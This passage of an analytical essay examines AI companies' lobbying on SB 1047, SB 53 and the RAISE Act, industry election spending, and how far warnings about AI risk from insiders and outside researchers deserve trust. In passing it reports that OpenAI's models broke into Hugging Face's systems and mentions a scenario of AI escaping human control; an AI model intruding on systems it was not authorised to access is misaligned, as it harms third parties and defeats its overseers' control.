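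Yew and Judge show that companies can use safety work to avoid regulation. Their examples include open-weight releases, for which Google obtained an exemption in the EU's AI Act. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, sought similar exemptions in SB 1047. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques are ineffective or that the companies developed them to avoid regulation, and a technique may both protect the public and help a company lobby.

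Anthropic's later behaviour is some evidence that it did not intend to use the immaturity of the tests as a permanent excuse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that the risks in 2023 and 2024 were too unclear for anyone to write good rules, so Anthropic asked for disclosure laws first. By June 2026 it thought the risks were clear enough for compulsory testing by outsiders, reports of safety incidents, and a government power to block or reverse a release. This was a large change from 2024, when it had wanted the state to wait for harm before punishing a company. The models had also changed a great deal, but the rules it now wanted arrived nearly two years later than the ones California could have had.

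### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but cannot stop it from releasing a model. Wiener dropped a requirement for independent audits before the bill passed.

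Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. The endorsement helped Wiener politically, but Anthropic gave up little by making it because, as the company itself said, the bill required what it and many of its competitors already did. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it suggested that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta said they were pleased with it.

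OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the groups campaigning for SB 53. The company demanded his private messages about the bill, among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk, who was suing it, was funding its critics. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode and accused OpenAI of intimidation. Even if OpenAI's explanation is true, it's hard to see why it needed messages about a state bill.

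New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill than California's SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The final version dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, although it gave companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

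OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the weaker version. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, along with SB 53 and an Illinois law, SB 315. That account leaves out earlier criticism from Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. When the stricter version was before Hochul, Clark said that it seemed too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic had not taken an official position. Bores disputed this, since the bill applied only to companies that had spent heavily on training.

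### Whether federal rules should override state laws

Companies often say they oppose state laws because they would rather have one national law. Federal preemption of state laws would save them from complying with fifty sets of rules. Whether it would leave them with more or less regulation depends on what replaces the state laws.

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, and warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri (2025) gives this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as an example of companies using competition with China to argue against regulation. He thinks the argument fails even if national security is all that matters, because a country that gave up safety rules for speed would soon lose the lead it had gained.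 By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

OpenAI's proposal is the hardest part of its record to reconcile with Altman's testimony. If Congress had overridden the state laws and left federal rules voluntary, no American law would have regulated the danger he had described to the Senate.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, with no federal safety law to replace what it would block. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it too. Microsoft had called in 2023 for licences for the most capable models, so its reported lobbying, like OpenAI's, is hard to reconcile with its public position. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

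Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times and called for a federal law that would make companies disclose their safety practices. He was willing to let that law override state laws. In 2025 this would have lost little, since the main state laws on frontier AI were also about disclosure, but it might have prevented states from going further. Anthropic later donated to a group that, according to WYSU (2026), opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". The strength of that position depends on what the group would accept as adequate.

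### Election spending

Two networks accounted for most of the AI industry's spending on the 2026 congressional elections. Both use super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. Both also have affiliated nonprofits that do not have to name their donors.

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Public First started a few months later to counter it. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First* give totals from federal filings, though the Public First figures predate the November election.

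| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25m each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m together | Anthropic, $40m to the affiliated nonprofit; Amodei and other Anthropic employees, $3.2m to the super PACs |
| Spent on congressional races | $37.6m | $23.3m |
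| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2m against him | $13.2m for him |

The filings don't show everything the networks raised. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By then, Anthropic had announced contributing only $20 million of that.

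The largest contest was in New York City, where Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, $21.3 million of it for or against him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a defeat for regulation. Other legislators may still have taken it as a warning against writing AI laws.

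OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were major donors to Leading the Future, the network that spent $8.2 million to defeat one of the act's authors. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said that the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct the network or have insight into its operations. This may well be true, and a gift from Brockman is not lobbying by OpenAI. But Brockman helps run the company, so it is reasonable to doubt how firmly its leaders support laws like RAISE.

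Some of OpenAI's employees disagreed with Brockman. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven of them had given over $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports stricter safety rules for frontier companies. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman later withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

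Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that the group could use the money only for policy work and educating the public, not to influence any candidate's election. But a group that gets $20 million for education can spend more of its other money on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that Public First Action gave super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it won't identify. The article also noted that the group lists accountability and transparency as its top issue in AI policy.

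Anthropic's spending fits its public statements much better than Brockman's fits OpenAI's. It is still weak evidence of sincerity, because a company seeking rules that would burden its competitors would also fund candidates who favour regulation. The $40 million was also a small amount for Anthropic, about 0.004% of the company's value, which Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts at close to $1 trillion. The Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, counts Anthropic among the companies trying to buy influence, and says that AI companies and their leaders and investors have given over $180 million. It objects that a few rich donors drown out the public, and this objection applies whether or not the donors want regulation.

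None of this spending was very successful. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, a share that Sledge's sources attributed to the industry's unpopularity. In competitive November races, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans that either side supported in the closest races also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

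### Bad bills and convenient ones

The table sets each company's requests beside its record on binding rules.

| Company | What it or its leaders asked for | What it did when rules were on offer | Overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A licensing agency (2023); mandatory national requirements (2026) | Sought lighter duties in the EU; opposed SB 1047; did not endorse SB 53; welcomed the weaker RAISE Act | Asked for it in 2025, with voluntary federal rules |
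| Anthropic | Disclosure laws (2025); compulsory tests and a power to block releases (2026) | Asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then cautiously favoured it; endorsed SB 53; welcomed the weaker RAISE Act | Opposed the ten-year ban; would accept it with a federal disclosure law |
| Google | A standards body that the industry funds (2026) | Sought lighter duties in the EU; opposed SB 1047 | Asked for it in 2025 |
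| Meta | Little; it prefers companies to handle their own safety | Opposed SB 1047; refused to sign the EU's code | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |
| Microsoft | Licences for the most capable models (2023) | Sought lighter duties in the EU; signed the EU's code | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |
| xAI | A pause (2023); review by competitors (2026) | Musk supported SB 1047; signed one chapter of the EU's code; sued to block a California law on disclosing training data | No clear record |

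Anthropic has the best record of the companies that asked for regulation, although it has usually preferred a weaker bill than the one proposed. OpenAI has the largest gap between what it asked for and what it supported, at least until 2026. Musk took a risk by supporting SB 1047, but xAI has gone to court to avoid a disclosure requirement. Meta has opposed strict rules fairly openly, so critics can't fairly accuse it of asking for regulation in public while fighting it in private.

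Much of this has innocent explanations. SB 1047's critics included people with no AI company to protect, such as Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, Democratic members of Congress from California. A company could sincerely want regulation and still agree with them that this bill was the wrong way to regulate. Different rules in every state would also be a real nuisance for companies, though New York reduced the problem by bringing its law closer to California's.

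Fear of acting alone can explain why a company doesn't slow down by itself, but it is a much weaker excuse for opposing a law that would bind its competitors too. SB 1047 would have applied to every large developer doing business in California, including foreign ones, so a company worried about careless competitors had a good reason to support it. The fear makes sense only for competitors the law wouldn't cover, such as a Chinese company that does no business in California.

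The least charitable explanation is that companies support weak laws to prevent strong ones. Philip Morris got federal cigarette regulation that also protected it from stricter state rules, and an AI company might hope for the same. If so, the company would probably support a weak bill while a strong one still had a chance, try to stop states from adding rules of their own, and lose interest in further regulation once the weak bill passed.

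OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 fits this fairly well. It wanted federal agreements to count as compliance with state law, asked for preemption without binding federal rules, and welcomed the RAISE Act after Hochul removed its strictest parts. Its 2026 call for mandatory national requirements fits less well, unless it expects those requirements to be weak and to override state laws. Anthropic's support for disclosure laws looked similar at first, especially because Amodei was willing to let a federal disclosure law override state laws. But Anthropic asked for much stricter rules after the disclosure laws passed, when a company that only wanted to prevent stricter rules could have kept quiet.

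Critics will find it easier this time to check whether Anthropic supports the rules it calls for, because the company released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside Amodei's June 2026 essay. If a legislator introduces a bill that closely follows the proposal, Anthropic will find it hard to object that the bill is badly written.

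## Whether researchers outside the companies give the same warnings

In an October 2026 essay, Scott Alexander argues that commercial interest doesn't explain the warnings about AI, and he calls the theories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He says that experts without ties to the big AI companies are just as worried as those who work there, and that the companies' leaders were worried long before they had companies.

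Alexander is not a neutral judge, because in 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI escaping human control, with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the worried experts he cites. Most of his evidence is sound, but he overstates the significance of some of it.

### A survey of 1,580 researchers

Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is a survey that the research group AI Impacts conducted in 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues, and Alexander says they were mostly academics with no company affiliation. He says over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

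Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains how they work in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It mostly describes the 2023 round but says the others were very similar. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at five large AI conferences or in one journal. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the group paid respondents, typically $50. About 15% answered, or 2,778 people. In 2024, 1,580 people answered. The response rate that year was probably much lower, since Grace mentions tens of thousands of people who didn't take part. Even if the group had invited only 20,000, the rate would have been 8%.

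Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Median probability, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, yet the people asked about it gave twice the probability. Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so the wording must have made the difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. Alexander doesn't specify the wording behind his "over half", so researchers may have been hardly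 more worried in 2024 than in 2023.

Some researchers objected to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some were based on the assumption that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. The three questions in the table don't depend on that assumption. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because respondents were asked about extinction without being told how it would happen.

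Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk. Grace more or less agrees, and writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She thinks they are useful mainly for refuting the claim, which people used to make, that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That is nearly enough for Alexander's argument against a corporate plot, which depends on what outsiders believe and not on whether they are right.

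His argument depends more on whether worried people were more likely to answer. AI Impacts has checked this in several ways. About 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so the unconcerned weren't quitting when they reached the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was still 5%. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia answered less often than average and gave higher probabilities, which would bias the result downward. We still don't know what the 85% who didn't respond think, but these checks make it unlikely that a few activists produced the result.

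A survey that mainly attracted worried people would produce much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before it began. Their question differed slightly from the one AI Impacts asked, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

Critics have another reason for suspicion because AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support work on existential risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little need to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend $100,000 paying respondents to make the survey less biased and then bias it on purpose.

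When AI Impacts compared groups of respondents in 2023, researchers in industry and in universities both gave median probabilities of at least 5%. Alexander doesn't mention this result, though it is the most relevant one to the charge of commercial interest. Industry researchers might still have been more worried, since both medians could be at least 5% and still differ, but the academics clearly had some worry too.

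### A survey that found little fear of extinction

A survey by a team at University College London appears to show the opposite. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether technology companies' priorities represented researchers' opinions. Only about 3% named existential risk when they could describe their worries in their own words. Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, stated the conclusion in the title of an article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

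Both surveys could be right. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here, and will name misinformation if a survey has room for only one or two worries. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely extinction is, while the London team measured whether it is the first thing they think of. Grace complains that the London survey had a response rate of only 4% and left out a fifth of the completed answers. These complaints are reasonable, although she was defending her own survey against a rival.

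Alexander is therefore wrong that outside experts are "just as concerned", if he means typical ones. Amodei's estimate of the risk is 10% to 25%, and Evan Hubinger's is over 10% within a decade. The median researcher in 2023 gave 5% or 10%, with no deadline or a distant one, and hardly any bring up extinction unprompted. But a large minority of researchers gave estimates like Amodei's, and most of them had no frontier model to sell. Commercial interest might explain why a company talks about extinction more than universities do, but it can't explain why so many academics take extinction seriously.

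Outside opinion may also have moved since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. They could favour that because they worry about job losses or cyberattacks, so the result isn't directly comparable with answers to a question about extinction.

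### Scientists and employees who walked away

Alexander also names individual researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 50%, and Bengio has warned that AI's effects could be catastrophic, but LeCun isn't worried.

Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio "was affiliated with a major AI company", but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years when he resigned in 2023. He is now an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and has no employer's product to promote. He was an early investor in Cohere, an AI company that would probably not benefit from public fear of AI. Bengio is the better example of an outsider, because he has spent his career at the University of Montreal. He co-founded a start-up, Element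 AI, but it was sold in 2020, well before he became known for warning about extinction.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose stock they had already earned. He refused, which put about $2 million at risk. After the press found out about these terms, OpenAI said it would not take earned stock from anyone, so he did not lose the money. He now runs a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, and thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone.

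Jacob Coxon did lose his Anthropic stock. He told Mills that employees must stay for six months before any of it vests, and he had been there for four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, which is plausible given the company's value, but Coxon doesn't seem to have published a figure. He kept his stock in OpenAI, which he accused of the same recklessness, so his warning could still cost him money. Mills notes that other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but only after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

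In the posts announcing his resignation, Coxon denied that the warnings were "a marketing stunt". He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If this is right, it is hard to reconcile with the theory that warnings are advertising, because a company using fear to sell its product would exaggerate in public and relax in private. However, this is one man's account of private conversations, and it is hard to check.

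Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Accounts of where he works now differ, so I would not give much weight to his being an outsider.

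Protest resignations can't show how common these worries are, because employees who don't share them have no reason to resign. But the resignations do show that some people with inside knowledge kept giving the warning, or gave it more loudly, after they stopped being paid by the companies that supposedly benefit from it.

### What company leaders said before they had companies

On 27 October 2013 Amodei took part in a conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk from superintelligence. The transcript runs to 62 pages. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. OpenAI launched two years later and Anthropic more than seven years later, so he wasn't preparing for a stock market listing.

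By July 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, which was still purely a nonprofit and had no significant product. He told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that so far consisted of him and Christiano. Alexander also quotes his fear of an arms race in which safety would suffer, and his hope that the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. Amodei's proposal in September 2026 was similar, so he didn't invent the idea of coordination to suit Anthropic.

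That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that AI labs form a coalition that would eventually work with an international body. He later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one side of an old dispute, but it suggests that people in the same company, with similar financial interests, disagreed about safety from early on.

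Sam Altman also called for regulation before he had a frontier AI company for it to protect. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The following month he wrote that governments should regulate its development. He was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he did have an interest in technology generally.

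These statements suggest that the critics may have cause and effect reversed. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI grew out of that exchange. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, largely because of disagreements about safety. Worry about AI led these people to start AI companies, and it presumably leads others to apply for jobs at them.

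This makes comparing insiders with outsiders less useful. If worried people are more likely to join Anthropic, its staff will be more worried than the average professor even if nobody there cares about the share price. Employees' signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* may therefore reflect who goes to work at frontier companies as much as what they see there.

Early statements also don't show that later ones are free of self-interest. Amodei had no stock in 2013 but has a great deal now. He could believe in the danger as sincerely as ever and still more readily see the merits of a rule that suits Anthropic.

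### What outsiders can gain from a warning

People outside the companies have interests too. A professor who warns about extinction may get grants, invitations and attention, and a nonprofit working to reduce that risk would have trouble raising money if donors stopped believing the risk was real. Bengio leads LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute.

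Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards existential risk and towards licences that would help the leading companies. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Paying the fellows' salaries does not mean that Open Philanthropy dictated their advice, but it did connect them indirectly to the industry.

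Much of this work comes from a small social circle. Holden Karnofsky, who also took part in the 2013 conversation, went on to lead Open Philanthropy, sit on OpenAI's board, marry Amodei's sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and take a job at Anthropic. People who know each other this well can influence one another's opinions, so the same warning from ten of them is weaker evidence than it would be from ten strangers. Academics who answer a survey by email are much closer to strangers, which is a good reason to give the survey more weight than a list of famous names.

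Funding may soon tie outside groups even more closely to the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only part of this projected money would go to AI safety. But a nonprofit that hopes for such donations needs donors to stay worried about AI and the companies to stay valuable, which gives it a reason to avoid asking for anything that would ruin them.

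The campaign for California's SB 1047 led to a more specific accusation. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in the Halloween 2024 issue of his newsletter, The Batch, Andrew Ng wrote that strict rules could create business for people who help companies comply, and mentioned a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of the bill. He was almost certainly referring to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, and the bill would have required developers to hire an auditor every year.

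Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest, whether or not it affected what he said. After the criticism, he announced that he would give up his shares in Gray Swan and challenged the venture investors who opposed the bill to do the same. He had organised the statement on extinction more than a year before the company became publicly known, so his stake in it is a poor explanation of why he was worried.

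Ng's broader theory could also apply to people with no conflict of interest. He says he has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, get attention and praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. After a few steps in that direction, he says, they feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views within two days, so the attention can be considerable.

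The theory reasonably explains why someone might exaggerate, and it weakens the evidence from Amodei's long record, since a man who has been warning about AI since 2013 would find it embarrassing to stop. It fits Hinton and Bengio poorly. Both had spent decades building the technology and had been much less worried about it before publicly changing their minds in 2023. A desire for consistency would have kept them quiet. The theory also explains little about the survey respondents' answers, since they got $50 and no publicity regardless of what they said.

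### The sceptics' interests

Rewards and consistency can also affect people who dismiss the danger. LeCun has left Meta and now runs an AI company worth about $3 billion, which is trying to build an alternative to the large language models sold by OpenAI and Anthropic. He gains if investors believe that those models are a dead end, which would also make them seem less dangerous. Venture investors such as Marc Andreessen would lose money if regulation held back the start-ups they own. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

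If these interests were enough to discredit the warnings, they would discredit the reassurances too. But sceptics can also point to early statements. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and LeCun dismissed such fears long before he had his present company. Ng was then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and Amodei worked in his lab there for about a year. They held opposite opinions despite having the same employer, so its interests can't have determined both.

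Many sceptics also have no commercial interest in AI. Van Erven is an academic, and so are many of the researchers who gave extinction a probability close to zero. Commercial interest therefore explains scepticism no better than it explains alarm. Several of the people giving warnings have resigned or risked money over them, while no prominent sceptic seems to have done anything comparable. This hardly counts against the sceptics, because someone who thinks AI is safe can keep working on it with a clear conscience.

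Ng writes that it is hard to guess what motivates any particular person, and that he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. That is also a good way to judge the sceptics. Huang's claim that market forces already reward safe products, for example, has a weakness unrelated to his Nvidia shares. Customers can punish a company that harms them, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face didn't need to be an OpenAI customer for that to happen.

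## How much weight to give a warning from an interested party

If a roofer says your roof is about to fall in and offers to replace it for $20,000, the offer is a reason to doubt the roofer, but it doesn't make the roof any safer. The roofer's motive stops mattering if you can climb up and look. Otherwise you have only the roofer's word, and it makes sense to ask whether the roofer would have said the same about a sound roof.

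Outsiders can usually check only some of the claims in a warning about AI. The evaluation group METR investigated and wrote about the attack on Hugging Face, so people can judge that part of Amodei's case for slowing down without trusting him. They depend much more on his word for his other claim, that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, advises policymakers to consider Amodei's views with "a degree of healthy skepticism" because of his stake in Anthropic. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much scepticism is appropriate.

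### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous is the same as odds of 1 to 9. On hearing a warning, the listener multiplies those odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of this warning if it isn't)

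Suppose a speaker would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real but, having something to gain, would also warn 60% of the time if it were not. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. A warning multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 14%. If the speaker would raise a false alarm only 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.5 and the probability rises to about 33%.

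If a speaker would warn 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the warning leaves the listener's estimate of the danger at 10%. A motive to warn can therefore make a warning uninformative, but it can't turn the warning into evidence that AI is safe. People make this mistake when they conclude that the danger must be fake because companies profit from talking about it.

The calculation also works for reassurance. Suppose the head of a chip company would call AI safe 90% of the time if it were safe, and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing that reassurance should lower a listener's estimate of the probability that AI is unsafe from 10% to about 7%.

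Two people who fully agree about a speaker's honesty can still reach very different conclusions about the danger if they started with different estimates of it. A warning from the more reliable speaker in the example would raise a 1% estimate to only about 4%, and a 50% estimate to 82%. Some arguments about whether to trust Amodei are probably about AI, but both sides find it easier to talk about Amodei.

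Nobody knows the true percentages for any real person, but some evidence helps in estimating them. A person who gave the same warning before having a company to promote, or who kept repeating it after giving up the stock, is less likely to be warning for the money. The warning could still be a false alarm for other reasons, such as honest error.

### Witnesses who know each other

If two people give the same warning, the listener can multiply the odds twice only if each person judges the matter separately. For example, two speakers of the more reliable kind each warn 90% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. The second speaker might not know the first, or might sometimes repeat what the first says.

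| The second speaker | Chance of danger after both have warned |
|---|---|
| Judges independently | 69% |
| Repeats the first speaker half the time, and otherwise judges independently | 44% |
| Always repeats the first speaker | 33% |

In the last case, the second warning adds nothing. This is why the small social circle around Anthropic and its early funders matters, even if everyone in it is honest. The 1,386 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* have a similar problem. Many of the signatories work together, and they had all just heard about the same attack on Hugging Face. Their agreement shows that concern is widespread inside the companies, but it isn't 1,386 separate pieces of evidence about the danger.

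Disagreement between friends doesn't lose credibility in the same way. Someone who contradicts a friend can't just be repeating what the friend says, so the disagreement must come from their own judgment. Yann LeCun has known Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for decades, and their friendship is no reason to discount his disagreement with them, although his AI company is.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

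Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert can communicate through cheap talk to a listener who knows that the expert's goals differ slightly from the listener's own.

Their mathematics fits AI warnings fairly well. Suppose the danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a company that knows the number wants the public to react as if it were 5 points higher. If people believed the company's exact figures, it would add 5 to each. Once people learned to subtract 5, the company would have to add 10, and so on, so nobody could trust an exact figure.

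Crawford and Sobel showed that the company can still tell the truth in rough categories. With a bias of 5 points, there can be at most three categories: below about 13, from 13 to 47, and above 47. If the danger is 13.3, the company would like a reaction of 18.3. A report of "low" gets a reaction of 6.7, the middle of the lowest category, and "medium" gets 30. The company's ideal is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. The highest category is the widest, so the most alarming report is also the least precise. If the bias reaches 25 points, the company can't communicate anything.

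To use the model, a listener must know how large the bias is and in which direction it runs, and people disagree about both for AI companies. The charges of regulatory capture and advertising assume that companies want the public to be more afraid than it should be. Jacob Coxon said that executives tone down their fears in public. If he is right, the bias runs the other way, and listeners should adjust the executives' statements upward.

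Actions can be more informative than statements. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why with an example about education. Suppose employers can't tell good workers from poor ones, and will pay an extra 1 to anyone with a certificate. If the effort of earning the certificate is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for a good worker and 1.5 for a poor one, only good workers will earn it. Employers can then use the certificate to identify good workers, even if earning it teaches them nothing.

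For an AI company, a costly signal of belief in the danger is an act that would be too expensive for a company that didn't believe in it. The signal works because the act costs a company that believes less than one that doesn't, and the size of the cost matters much less. Giving up $1 billion is a poor signal if the publicity brings in $2 billion, while a much smaller sacrifice could be a good one if it has no other benefit.

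### Speaking against one's own interest

Psychologists have tested whether people notice a speaker's interests, and mostly they do. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students what looked like newspaper interviews in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

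Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) distinguished two reasons for distrusting a speaker. Their participants read a speech by a mayoral candidate who wanted to stop a company from polluting a river. Some had learned about the candidate's background and others about his audience, which was described as either pro-business or pro-environment, as was the background. The speech was more persuasive when it was the opposite of what participants expected. They doubted the candidate's sincerity when the speech suited his audience, but when it suited his background, they had more reason to think that he was sincere but had seen only one side.

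Critics of AI companies usually suspect that warnings are insincere and point to how they benefit investors. A one-sided background is at least as likely to be the problem. Someone who joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and who works all day with people who share those worries, may say what they believe and still overestimate the danger. Neither testing for insincerity nor looking at what people have sacrificed would reveal this error.

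These experiments also show how a company could win more trust than it deserves. An executive who asks for regulation appears to be speaking against the company's interest, like the criminal who wanted stronger courts. But critics who allege regulatory capture say the regulation would help the company, and a listener who hasn't checked that will be too impressed. Similarly, an admission of weakness may be only partly against the speaker's interest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, reported Amodei's admission that his company struggled to balance safety with profit. Customers might not like to hear that, but it also supports his argument that companies need outside rules.

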